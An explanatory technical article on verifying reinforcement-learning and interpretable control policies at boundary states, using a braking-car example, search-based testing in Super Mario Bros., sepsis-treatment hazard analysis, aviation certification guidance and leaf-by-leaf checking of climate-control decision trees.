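# Verifying control policies at boundary states: interpretable and neural controllers compared

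## What does it mean to verify a controller on boundary states?

A control policy, or controller, is a rule that maps each state of a system to an action. One of the simplest is a thermostat's rule, which turns the heat on below a set temperature and off above it. Engineers have long written such rules by hand, but many newer ones come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. Policies trained this way can perform very well on average, but because the average mostly reflects ordinary moments, they may still fail in the few states where a single wrong action makes an accident unavoidable. Verifying a controller means establishing that it meets a stated requirement in every state the requirement covers, including those few.

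### States, actions and the point of no return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. That probability depends only on the current state and action, so a state has to contain everything that matters for what comes next. For example, a car's state has to include its speed as well as its position. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state s. When the policy and system run together, they form a *closed loop*, in which each action changes the state and each new state determines the next action.

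*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) defines unsafe, bad and boundary states. An *unsafe* state is one that counts as a failure, such as a collision. A state is *bad* if every policy that starts there reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. A state s is a *boundary* state if it is not bad but at least one action there has a positive probability of leading to a bad state. In symbols, with B for the set of bad states, this means s ∉ B and P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some action a and some s′ in B.

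These definitions give slightly odd results when actions have random outcomes. A state from which the best policy still crashes 99 times in 100 is not bad, because the probability of a crash is below 1. But any chance of entering a bad state, however small, is enough to make a state a boundary state, so nearly every state on an icy road might qualify. These problems don't arise if each action has only one possible result.

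Roboticists call bad states *inevitable collision states*. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts the definition to aircraft, so that a state is one if every path the vehicle can physically follow from it eventually enters forbidden territory. Proving that a state is bad therefore requires ruling out every collision-free path, since a single one is enough to show that it isn't.

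### The braking car

Consider a car heading for a stopped obstacle. Its state consists of the gap d to the obstacle in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Every 0.1 s the controller chooses either to coast at constant speed or to brake at 5 m/s², the maximum braking rate. A state is unsafe if d is below zero.

Braking from speed v at 5 m/s² takes a distance of v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10. A state is therefore recoverable if d ≥ v²/10, and bad if d is smaller. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the limit is 40 m. Now suppose the car coasts for one more period, which uses up 2 m without slowing it. From a gap of 43 m that leaves 41 m, still enough to stop. From 41 m it leaves 39 m, and no later action can prevent the crash. So the boundary states at 20 m/s are the gaps from 40 m up to, but not including, 42 m. At any speed they satisfy

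v²/10 ≤ d < v²/10 + 0.1v

| Speed | Shortest recoverable gap | Boundary states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m up to 11 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 m up to 42 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 90 m up to 93 m |
| 36.1 m/s (130 km/h) | 130.4 m | 130.4 m up to 134.0 m |

The band is exactly as wide as the distance the car covers in one period. A car coasting towards the obstacle therefore lands in the band once, which is its last chance to start braking.

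There is little point in testing below the band. At 20 m/s and 39 m every controller crashes, so a crash there is not evidence against any of them. For this reason, Tappler and colleagues depart from ordinary software testing. Software testers who check a boundary value also try inputs slightly to either side of it, but Tappler and colleagues avoid testing states where the agent has already lost. They used an automatic search to find boundary states in the video game Super Mario Bros., and started neural agents from those states after training them for 80,000 episodes. The safest agent failed about 10% of the simplest tests and the least safe about 38%. Agents with higher reward tended to fail less often (the correlation between reward and failure rate was −0.7), so average performance is some sign of safety, but not a sufficient one.

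Whether a state is bad depends on the model. If the car could steer, it might swerve round the obstacle from 39 m. If the road were wet and the brakes managed only 4 m/s², the limit at 20 m/s would move from 40 m out to 50 m. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without driver input, defines an "imminent collision risk" as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avert. With a stopped obstacle and a speed of 20 m/s, that again means a gap of 40 m or less. This is a regulatory threshold, though, rather than a physical limit as in the toy model. A car on a dry road can usually brake harder than 5 m/s², and the regulation provides for an emergency manoeuvre in these situations to avoid the collision or soften it.

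### Three things called a boundary

The curve d = v²/10 is the edge of the recoverable states. The brakes and the laws of motion determine it, so it is the same whichever policy drives the car. Engineers also use "boundary" for two different things, and confusing them puts tests in the wrong places.

A *range limit* is an extreme value of an input within the conditions the controller has to handle. Regulation No. 157 caps speed at 130 km/h, and each manufacturer declares a maximum for its own system below that cap. The original cap was 60 km/h, and raising it moved the range limit without changing any car's braking ability. A car at 130 km/h with 500 m of clear road ahead is at a range limit but in no danger, since it needs about 130 m to stop. A car at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m is not at an extreme of either input, but its next decision could make a crash unavoidable. A test plan built from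 the extremes of each input would miss this second state.

The other is a *switching surface*, a property of the policy: the set of states at which it changes from one action to another. For the rule "brake if the gap is under 50 m, otherwise coast", the switching surface is the line d = 50 at every speed. At 20 m/s the rule is safe because the car starts braking before it reaches the boundary band at 42 m. At 30 m/s the band lies between 90 and 93 m, and the car coasts through it. Starting from 91 m, it begins to brake at 49 m and hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s. The rule works only up to roughly 21.8 m/s. Tests clustered around the switching surface would not expose the fault, because at 20 m/s the car stops in time, and at 30 m/s a gap of 50 m is already a bad state, where any policy would crash.

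### Single decisions and whole runs

A *one-step property* restricts the action chosen in each state of some region, without regard to what follows. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call such checks step-wise and illustrate them with a robot that has an obstacle directly ahead. Its sensors are slightly noisy, so the region X contains every reading within a small distance of the nominal one. The set Y of forbidden actions contains "forward". The policy π violates the property if π(x) ∈ Y for some x in X. This check requires no model of the robot's surroundings. For the car, the natural one-step property forbids coasting anywhere in the boundary band.

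A *trajectory property* holds if the closed loop, started from any state in a given set, never reaches an unsafe state. Checking it requires a model of how the system's state changes over time.

A policy can satisfy a one-step property and still fail over time. Suppose the car has a third action, gentle braking at 1 m/s², and the property requires only that it brake, gently or hard, throughout the band. A policy that always brakes gently satisfies the property in every state, but the car needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it crashes. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, faced a milder version of this problem in the heating and cooling of buildings. They require the controller to choose a temperature setting above the room's current temperature when the room is too cold and below it when the room is too warm, but they deliberately don't specify by how much. If a room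 is only 0.5 °C too warm and the weather is cooling it quickly, the lowest setting satisfies this one-step property, but holding it for the 15 minutes until the next decision may make the room too cold. Inside the comfort range, where neither direction is obviously right, they instead use a trajectory property, which requires the room to stay in the range with at least a probability that the building's manager picks.

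Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as small errors compound over a long run. The two-action car avoids this problem if its policy brakes in every boundary state. Full braking leaves the margin d − v²/10 unchanged, and coasting outside the band never uses it up, so the car always stays recoverable. In such cases, a proof that each decision at the edge of the safe set is correct also proves that whole runs are safe, provided the model is right.

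### Proof over a region, test at a point

A test runs the controller from one state and records what happens. The boundary band at 20 m/s contains infinitely many gaps, and each approach visits one of them. A neural policy might brake everywhere in the band except between 40.30 and 40.31 m. If starting gaps are evenly spread and the car coasts until it reaches the band, this policy would crash in one approach out of 200, and a set of 100 random test runs would miss the fault about 60% of the time. More runs reduce the risk of missing it but can't eliminate it.

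Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also could not check states one by one, because each state in their toy version of the video game Pong consists of five real numbers, for the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. Instead, they proved their controller correct for a whole set of starting states at once. For such a proof, engineers write the policy, the region of states to check and the opposite of the desired property as logical constraints, and a program called a solver searches for a state that satisfies them all. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give the example of checking whether a simulated lunar lander's policy ever fires the engine that pushes the craft downwards when it is close to the ground. If the solver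 finds a state where this happens, that state is a counterexample. If it proves that the constraints have no solution, the policy never does this anywhere in the region.

Researchers also search for counterexamples without attempting a proof. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach, called *falsification*, among others. One crash from a recoverable state shows that the controller is unsafe, but failing to find a crash doesn't prove it safe. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, similarly separates sampling methods, including falsification and the estimation of failure probabilities, from formal methods, including reachability analysis, which computes every state a system can enter.

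The value of a proof depends on the region and property chosen for it. The 50 m rule is provably safe over all recoverable states up to 20 m/s. It is not safe over a region extended to 130 km/h, because it fails at a gap of 91 m and a speed of 30 m/s. Kohler and colleagues call the design of queries that cover all the risks an open problem, and they used random queries for their own timing experiments.

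### Readable policies and safe policies

The 50 m rule is *interpretable*, meaning a person can read it and trace how it produces an action. Small decision trees, lookup tables and short programs are the standard examples. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 88 works on interpretable policies, with decision trees the most common form and equations the least common. A decision tree is a branching series of comparisons, such as "speed above 20 m/s?", that ends in an action at each leaf, so anyone can read its switching surface from the thresholds. A *neural* policy passes the state through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. It also has a switching surface, often a complicated one, but that surface depends on all the weights jointly and isn't written out anywhere in the policy.

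It is less clear how small a tree must be to count as readable. Kohler and colleagues find no agreed definition of interpretability for policies. They use "simulatability", which can mean how easily a person can compute one action or how easily a person can read the entire policy. Single actions are easy to compute from a tree because each decision follows only one path, but a deep tree can be harder to read in full than a compact network. Their measurements, which use running time and program size as proxies for human readers, fit this pattern. Trees did better on time, while networks sometimes did better on size. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, hold that a policy must be compact enough to read and simulate, not just written in an explicit form.

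A readable rule can also be unsafe. The 50 m rule is easy to follow, and so is this small tree: up to 10 m/s, brake below 11 m; above that and up to 20 m/s, brake below 42 m; at higher speeds, brake below 135 m. Only the tree is safe up to 130 km/h, but showing this requires a calculation of stopping distances that neither contains. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert certain neural controllers into exactly equivalent trees, so each tree acts unsafely in every state where the original network does.

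An and colleagues describe their climate-control trees as fully interpretable. That is fair in the sense that a person can follow any single decision, but few people would read all 1,646 leaves of the tree they built for Tucson, Arizona. When they checked that tree, 88 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms. A smaller tree for Pittsburgh, with 599 leaves, had no leaves that broke it. Because each leaf covers an identifiable set of conditions, the algorithm that found the faulty leaves could also correct them by replacing each faulty setting with the middle of the comfort range.

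## How do engineers choose the boundary states?

One line of algebra gives the boundary states for the braking car, but few real systems are that simple. For the rest, engineers use standards and expert judgement, calculate backwards from a crash, search for boundary states in a simulator, or rank states by how much the decision there matters. Nearly all of this work concerns the system rather than the policy, so engineers can usually test a decision tree and a neural network on the same states.

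### Standards and hazard lists

Programmers sometimes write "less than" where they mean "at most", a mistake that only matters at the edge of a range. Testers traditionally catch such mistakes with boundary-value testing. If a routine accepts altitudes from 0 to 10,000 feet, a tester tries 0 and 10,000, the values just above and below each, and one ordinary altitude in between. One ordinary altitude is enough because the program should treat them all alike. Testers call such a group of inputs an equivalence class.

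DO-178C, the standard by which aviation authorities judge conventional airborne software, builds on the same idea. Engineers derive tests from the written requirements, and must include the boundary values of each input's valid range and some invalid values. For the most critical software, the tests must also take every branch in the code both ways. This suits a small decision tree well. A tree written as code consists entirely of branches, so full branch coverage tests every leaf, and engineers can read the boundary values from the thresholds. A neural network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a few tests can execute all of its code while exercising very little of its behaviour. For both kinds of policy, the limits of each input's range may be far from the boundary states.

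In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a second version of its guidance for learned components and described it as a usable first set of objectives rather than definitive rules. The guidance focuses on the data rather than the code. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one objective is for the test data to cover the whole operational design domain, meaning all the conditions the system is built for, with the "necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data in each, but does not specify how an applicant shows that the coverage is complete.

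That guidance did not yet cover reinforcement learning. A proposed third version, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds it, along with symbolic AI (techniques based on explicit rules and logic). In November 2025 the agency had also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, quotes the agency as saying that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and excludes safety-related systems that keep learning in service. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", but leaves them to find the edge cases.

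Stefani and colleagues propose a way to make the coverage requirement concrete, and try it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They describe each encounter by the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time left until they are closest, and the previous advisory. With 100 bins for altitude difference, 32 for each vertical speed, 60 for time and nine possible previous advisories, there are about 55 million combinations. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows. Each row matches only one combination, so the data could cover at most 4% of them.

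The method therefore removes combinations that physics makes irrelevant. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically at the model's top speed, 3,200 feet per minute each, close about 107 feet every second. With five seconds left they can close only about 530 feet, so a pair 1,400 feet apart needs no test. Because the pruning removes only impossible or harmless combinations, it keeps encounters where it is too late for the policy to help, such as two aircraft at the same altitude with a second to go. This pruning and the method's other steps cut the space by roughly 60% and left an explicit list of the bins that still lack a test. Stefani and colleagues call coverage a precondition for correct behaviour rather than a guarantee of it. One test fills a bin, even if the policy behaves differently elsewhere in that bin.

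In hazard analysis, experts first list what could go wrong, then work backward to the states and decisions that would cause it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The system suggests doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. No simulator reproduces a septic patient well enough to locate a point of no return, and doctors do not agree on the best doses. So the team used clinical experts and the medical literature to describe four situations in which a dose would be clearly too low or too high.

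| Patient's state | Hazardous decision | Data points in that state | How often clinicians took the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
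| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 L of accumulated fluid | The highest fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how full the circulation is. Each row of the table is a one-step property, like An and colleagues' temperature rules for buildings, but violating it could have much more serious consequences.

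Festor and colleagues checked these properties on 984,269 data points from an intensive-care database. Clinicians had taken one of the hazardous decisions 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. It did better than the clinicians in three of the situations. In the third row of the table, which has the fewest cases, the difference was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for every hazardous decision, an amount chosen by trial and error. The count fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure, which is a modest improvement for a safety requirement. A penalty makes an action less attractive without ruling it out, and the retrained system still recommended a hazardous dose at 1.9% of all data points.

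It is doubtful whether these are boundary states in the strict sense. Clinicians gave little or no treatment in more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure, more often when the patient was otherwise relatively well, so they may have judged the pressure tolerable. Some patients were probably at the end of life, despite the team's efforts to exclude them, and some had conditions for which doctors raise blood pressure on purpose. The records don't show which patients were still recoverable or which decisions were mistakes. The blood-pressure thresholds are not exact either, so the team compared the AI with the clinicians over a range of limits instead of relying on one.

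A list of hazards drawn up by experts can also be incomplete. Festor and colleagues mention one they left out, giving a rapid dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure, and say there are many more. Their procedure, AMLAS, is iterative, so engineers can add hazards and retrain. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning in general. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision.

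### Working backwards from the crash

If engineers have a model of the system, they can compute the bad states instead of asking experts for them. The computation starts with the set of unsafe states. It adds every state in which all the available actions lead into the set, then repeats this with the larger set until it finds no more states to add. Every state outside the final set is recoverable, and the boundary states are the recoverable ones with at least one action that leads into the set. This version assumes that each action has one possible result. If outcomes are random, the computation also has to track probabilities.

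For the car at 20 m/s, the first pass marks all gaps under 1.975 m, the distance the car covers in 0.1 s even under full braking. The limit rises to 3.9 m on the second pass, 17.5 m on the tenth and 30 m on the twentieth. It reaches 40 m on the fortieth pass and stays there, because the car has stopped after braking for 40 periods. The formula v²/10 gives the same limit, but the computation needs only the one-period model of the car, which makes it useful for systems where nobody knows such a formula.

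The difficulty is the size of the state space. The car's state has two numbers, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 cells. If the obstacle is another moving car, its speed adds a third number and the grid grows to a million cells. With six numbers, the grid has a trillion cells. A computer that checks a million cells a second would need more than eleven days for a single pass over that grid, and the car example took 40 passes. Each added variable multiplies the work by 100, or by more on a finer grid, which engineers call the curse of dimensionality.

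A grid also makes the boundary less precise, because some cells contain both recoverable and bad states and the engineer has to give each cell a single label. Labeling a mixed cell bad is the cautious choice for a controller that must avoid bad states, but in a test plan it excludes the recoverable states closest to the boundary. Labeling it recoverable keeps those states but adds some tests that no controller could pass.

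Errors in the model cause a similar problem. Suppose engineers assume dry-road braking and place their tests for 20 m/s at gaps of 40 to 42 m. On the wet road from the earlier example, where the limit is 50 m, every controller would crash in all of those tests, and the engineers would not test the states that separate good controllers from bad ones.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the grid by learning the boundary from recorded runs, some safe and some not. The paper calls bad states dead ends. Its method trains a recovery policy only to avoid failure, along with a "safety critic", a function that estimates how much failure lies ahead under that policy. The critic discounts a failure by a factor γ for each step of delay. If the recovery policy is the best possible and each action has one result, the critic's value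 is 0 in every safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in every dead end, where H is the largest number of steps a failure can take to arrive. For the car at 20 m/s, H is 40. With γ = 0.99, every dead end then scores at least 0.68, so any cut-off between 0 and 0.68 separates dead ends from safe states.

Whether a test state is recoverable depends on the best available policy, which may be much better than the policy under test. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. A critic that scores the beginner's driving would mark the whole road as unsafe, but one that scores an expert's driving would mark only the places where even the expert couldn't get back on the road.

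Zhang and colleagues use their boundary to override dangerous actions during training, but in principle it could also supply test states. However, the clean separation between 0 and γ^(H−1) holds only for a perfect critic. A trained critic makes errors, and it has the least data on states that rarely occur in the recorded runs, which can easily include boundary states.

### Searching a simulator

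Many systems can be simulated well enough even though nobody can write down their rules as a table of probabilities. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* needs only a simulator. Its algorithm is a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, as a person might in a maze.

The search begins in the starting state and tries one action after another, each from the state the last one led to. When it runs into an unsafe state, it goes back one step and tries a different action. If every action from a state has failed, it marks that state as explored and goes back another step. It stops when it reaches the goal. This produces a path from start to finish, which Tappler and colleagues call the reference trace, and a set of abandoned states. A boundary state is a state on the path from which the search entered an abandoned state and had to turn back. In the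 paper's worked example, the path has five states, two of which are boundary states, and the search abandoned six others.

Random outcomes complicate this, because an action that looks safe once may fail the next time. The search therefore repeats each action. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of missing it in n tries is (1 − p)^n. To see it with confidence c, that chance must be no more than 1 − c, which gives

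n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9 the result is 21.9, so the search must repeat every action 22 times in every state. This is a little low for finding every outcome, because the formula covers one outcome at a time. If an action had ten equally likely outcomes, 22 tries would reveal all ten only about 30% of the time. Rarer outcomes also take more repetitions to find, about 2,300 for the same confidence at p = 0.001.

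Tappler and colleagues build three sets of tests from the boundary states. Each test replays a recorded sequence of actions to bring the system to a starting state, then lets the agent control it for a fixed number of steps (40 in their experiments). The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within those steps.

In the simple suite, the agent takes control at each boundary state. In the interval suite, it also takes control a few steps earlier and later on the same path, as testers do when they try values just off a boundary. In the action-coverage suite, the replay stops k steps before the boundary state, and each test forces a different sequence of k actions before the agent takes over. The suite covers every possible sequence, so with five actions and k = 3 there are 125 tests for each boundary state.

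Tests in the first two suites start from states on the reference trace. An agent can pass them, because the trace continues from each of those states to the goal. The action-coverage suite doesn't guarantee this. A forced sequence of actions near the edge can take the agent over it, and the procedure discards a test only if the game repeatedly ends during the replay. Some failures in that suite may therefore be crashes that no agent could have prevented.

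In the Super Mario Bros. experiments, the agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the simple tests, while the agent with the largest set of actions failed 38%. Every agent failed tests in all three suites. The agents failed least at the boundary states early in the level, which they had visited most during training. The interval suite exposed failures at the third and fourth boundary states that the simple suite had missed. Reward and failures had a correlation of −0.7 across agents at four stages of training, but among the agents with little training, the safest one earned the lowest reward and would have been rejected if reward were the criterion.

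The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster. The drawback of such a quick search is that it explores only one route through the level. Another route would pass through different boundary states, and the agent under test may take that route instead. The agent may also fail at a state on the reference trace that it would never reach on its own. Such a failure is a real fault in the policy, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would fail in use.

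The search also used only the two moves to the right, which were enough to finish most levels. An agent that could slow down or turn back might have survived some of the states the search abandoned. The tests next to those states are still fair, but they may be less critical than they seem.

### Ranking states by how much the decision matters

Because the formal definition of a boundary state counts even the smallest risk, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use a graded measure instead. For each state s and action a, they compute e_opt(s, a), the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could still achieve after taking a. The importance of a state is the largest difference between two of its actions:

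rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′)]

In the car's boundary band, the best-case probability of staying safe is 1 after braking and 0 after coasting, so the rank is 1. On an icy road where coasting lowers that probability by one percentage point, the rank is 0.01. In a bad state every action scores 0, so the rank is 0, and the formula keeps these states from the front of the queue without a separate check.

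The ranking is part of a loop that computes two bounds for every state. The optimistic bound is the probability of staying safe if the policy chooses the best action in every state where the algorithm has not yet checked its decision. The pessimistic bound assumes the worst action in those states. If the pessimistic bound meets the safety requirement, the policy is safe from that state. If the optimistic bound falls short, the policy is unsafe from there. Otherwise, the state remains undecided. The algorithm then queries the policy in the highest-ranked undecided states, removes from the model the actions the policy did not choose there, and recomputes the bounds. These updates never lower the pessimistic bound or raise the optimistic one.

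The rule "brake if the gap is under 50 m" shows how this exposes a fault. At 30 m/s the boundary band runs from 90 to 93 m, so the algorithm might first check what the policy does at 91 m. The policy coasts, so the algorithm adds that state to the unsafe list. Until then 94 m didn't need checking, because a car that coasted from 94 to 91 m could still brake in time. Now that the policy is known to coast at 91 m, coasting at 94 m would lead to a crash, so the algorithm checks 94 m next. The policy coasts there too. The unsafe region keeps extending to larger gaps until it includes every gap from which the rule would lead to a crash at that speed.

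Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid with lava in it, surrounded by slippery tiles, where an agent's position and orientation give 196 states. One neural policy had always started training from the same place. The algorithm classified every state after checking only 33 of the policy's decisions, and found 145 states safe and 51 unsafe. When it used the same bounds but chose states at random, it had to check nearly all of them. A second policy, which had started its training from random places, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

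In the next test, a drone had to fly between buildings in the wind. The test had 25,517 states and required a 95% probability of safety. Other researchers had designed the control policies specifically to be safe. At the three lowest of the five wind settings, the policies met the requirement in every state where any policy could. At the second-strongest setting, the policy failed in 15 states where another policy could have met the requirement, and at the strongest setting it failed in 775 such states.

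The comparison with random testing shows why recoverability matters. At the second-strongest setting, 50,000 random queries produced an average of 613 failed tests. The policy fell short where a better one would not have in only 15 of the 25,517 states, so few of those failures can have been the policy's fault. Most must have come from states where no policy could meet the requirement, or from chance failures in states where this policy did meet it. An engineer who counted failures would have thought the policy far worse than it was, and would have had to sort through all of them to find the few it caused.

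For larger problems, the team groups similar high-ranking states and tests a fifth of each group. If any tested state fails, the team treats the whole group as unsafe; otherwise, it treats the group as safe. On the Atari game Skiing, which has about 2.2 million states, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. However, it no longer proves the policy safe, because it can miss a faulty decision among the untested four-fifths of a group, like the narrow gap in a policy that brakes almost everywhere in the band.

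Even without grouping, the bounds are only as accurate as the model, which must be complete and include the probability of every transition. The algorithm queries the policy less often, but each round still computes bounds for every state in the model, so the computation grows with dimension just as it does when working backwards from the crash. A limited number of tests can also miss small risks that add up. A policy that takes a 1% risk a hundred times in a row survives only 37% of the time, yet each of those decisions may rank near the bottom and go unexamined if testing stops early. A wide gap between the two bounds would still show the engineer that the result is uncertain.

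The method treats the policy as a black box and needs only the action it chooses in a given state, so it works for both trees and networks. The policy must always choose the same action in the same state. Pranger and colleagues plan to extend the method to policies that choose at random. They also plan to combine it with techniques that learn a discrete model of a continuous system, because someone currently has to supply that model by hand.

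## How is a decision tree checked over a whole region of states?

A decision tree cuts the state space into boxes. Each split compares one variable with a number, so the path from the root to a leaf is a list of limits, such as "speed at most 20 m/s and gap above 45 m". These limits define a box, which is a rectangle when there are two variables and may be open on some sides. The policy takes the same action everywhere inside a box, and every state lies in exactly one box. An engineer can therefore check a one-step property over infinitely many states by checking each leaf once.

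This holds for axis-aligned trees, the usual kind, in which each split uses a single variable. A split that compares two variables, such as "gap less than twice the speed", makes a slanted cut, and the leaves cover irregular shapes that take more computation to handle.

### The algorithm and its cost

The check needs the tree, the region of states that the property covers, and a rule for which actions the property allows there. It then works down the tree:

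1. Start at the root with a box that contains every state the controller might meet.
2. At a split such as "x ≤ c", give one branch the part of the box where x is at most c, and give the other branch the rest.
3. At a leaf, intersect the leaf's box with the region. If the two don't overlap, the leaf passes.
4. If they do overlap, test whether the property allows the leaf's action in every state of the overlap. If it doesn't, report a state where the action is wrong.

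If every leaf passes, the property holds throughout the region, because the boxes leave no gaps. If step 4 is exact, there are also no false alarms, because each failure comes with a state in which the policy takes a forbidden action.

The time this check takes depends on the size of the tree and hardly at all on the size of the state space. Intersecting a leaf's box with the box being checked takes two comparisons per variable. The larger of An and colleagues' climate-control trees has 1,646 leaves and six input variables, so it needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do almost instantly. A grid with only 20 values for each of the six variables would have 64 million cells. The curse of dimensionality can still apply if extra variables require a deeper tree, because each extra level of splits can double the number of leaves.

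Step 4 is trivial if the property bans certain actions in every state. More often, the allowed actions depend on the state, so the engineer has to find the state in the overlap where the action is most likely to be wrong.

### The braking car's tree

Suppose a decision tree with four leaves controls the braking car, which drives at up to 25 m/s. As before, the property forbids coasting in the boundary band, so a coasting leaf is safe if d − 0.1v ≥ v²/10 throughout its box.

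The margin in this inequality shrinks as the gap shortens and as the speed rises. Its lowest value in any box is at the corner with the shortest gap and the highest speed, so one calculation there shows whether the inequality holds across the whole leaf.

| Leaf | Worst corner | Gap after coasting | Gap needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v at most 20, d at most 45: brake | – | – | – | Passes |
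| v at most 20, d above 45: coast | v = 20, d = 45 | 43 m | 40 m | Passes |
| v from 20 to 25, d at most 60: brake | – | – | – | Passes |
| v from 20 to 25, d above 60: coast | v = 25, d = 60 | 57.5 m | 62.5 m | Fails |

At the failing corner, 25 m/s and 60 m, no policy could avoid a crash, so the failure there is not a fair counterexample. But the leaf has no upper limit on the gap, and at slightly larger gaps it contains recoverable states where the tree still coasts. From 63 m the car could stop, but after another period of coasting it has 60.5 m left and needs 62.5 m.

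Random tests would probably miss this fault. It affects only speeds above 24 m/s and, at those speeds, a strip of gaps at most 2.5 m wide. If a tester drew speeds evenly between 20 and 25 m/s and gaps evenly between 60 and 500 m, about one test in 1,200 would start in the faulty strip.

The simplest repair is to move the threshold from 60 to 65 m. At the worst corner, the car then has 62.5 m left after coasting, exactly what it needs. The states between 60 and 65 m move to the neighbouring leaf, which still passes the check because it brakes. An engineer would choose 66 m or more, because 65 m leaves no margin for a sensor that overstates the gap by a few centimetres.

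Changing the leaf's action to "brake" would also satisfy the property, but the car could then never hold a speed above 20 m/s. The engineer could instead split the leaf at 24 m/s and keep the 60 m threshold below that speed, which changes fewer decisions but makes the tree bigger.

The worst corner is easy to find here because the margin either only rises or only falls as each variable increases. If the margin both rose and fell within a box, the engineer could compute a guaranteed lower bound on it, and split the box into smaller ones if the bound was too loose to be conclusive.

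### Climate control in Pittsburgh and Tucson

An and colleagues applied leaf-by-leaf checking to heating and cooling in a simulated five-zone building of 463 m², using January weather for Pittsburgh and Tucson. Every 15 minutes the controller chooses a setpoint, the temperature that the heating or cooling system aims for. It bases the choice on the room's temperature, the number of people present and four weather variables (outdoor temperature, humidity, wind and solar radiation). The winter comfort range is 20 to 23.5 °C. The three criteria described earlier require a setpoint below the room's temperature when the room is too warm (the too-warm rule), a setpoint above it when the room is too cold (the too-cold rule), and a minimum probability that a comfortable room stays comfortable.

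The trees copy a controller that nobody could check in this way. That controller predicts the next room temperature using a model learned from the building's past data. At each decision, it draws 1,000 random sequences of setpoints, runs each 20 steps ahead through the model, and applies the first setpoint of the best sequence. Because the sequences are random, its decisions are too. In ten runs of the same simulated day, its chances of choosing its lowest setting, 15 °C, and its highest, 22 °C, were each above 10% at the same moment.

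To get a fixed policy, An and colleagues ran this controller repeatedly on each of many inputs and recorded its most frequent choice. A standard tree-fitting algorithm then turned the inputs and choices into a tree. The researchers estimated that covering all inputs evenly, with 20 values for each of five variables and half a second per sample, would take 444 hours. This was too long, so they drew inputs from the historical records and added a little random noise, which meant that most of the tree's examples came from common weather. This saves time but leaves the tree with the fewest examples in unusual states, which makes a check over the whole region more valuable.

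| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected for the too-warm rule | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected for the too-cold rule | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |

The 88 corrected leaves are about 5% of Tucson's tree. Both trees may be much larger than necessary. An and colleagues found that control performance levelled off within 100 training examples, and a tree fitted to 100 examples has at most 100 leaves. A tree of that size would be far easier to read and might have controlled the buildings about as well.

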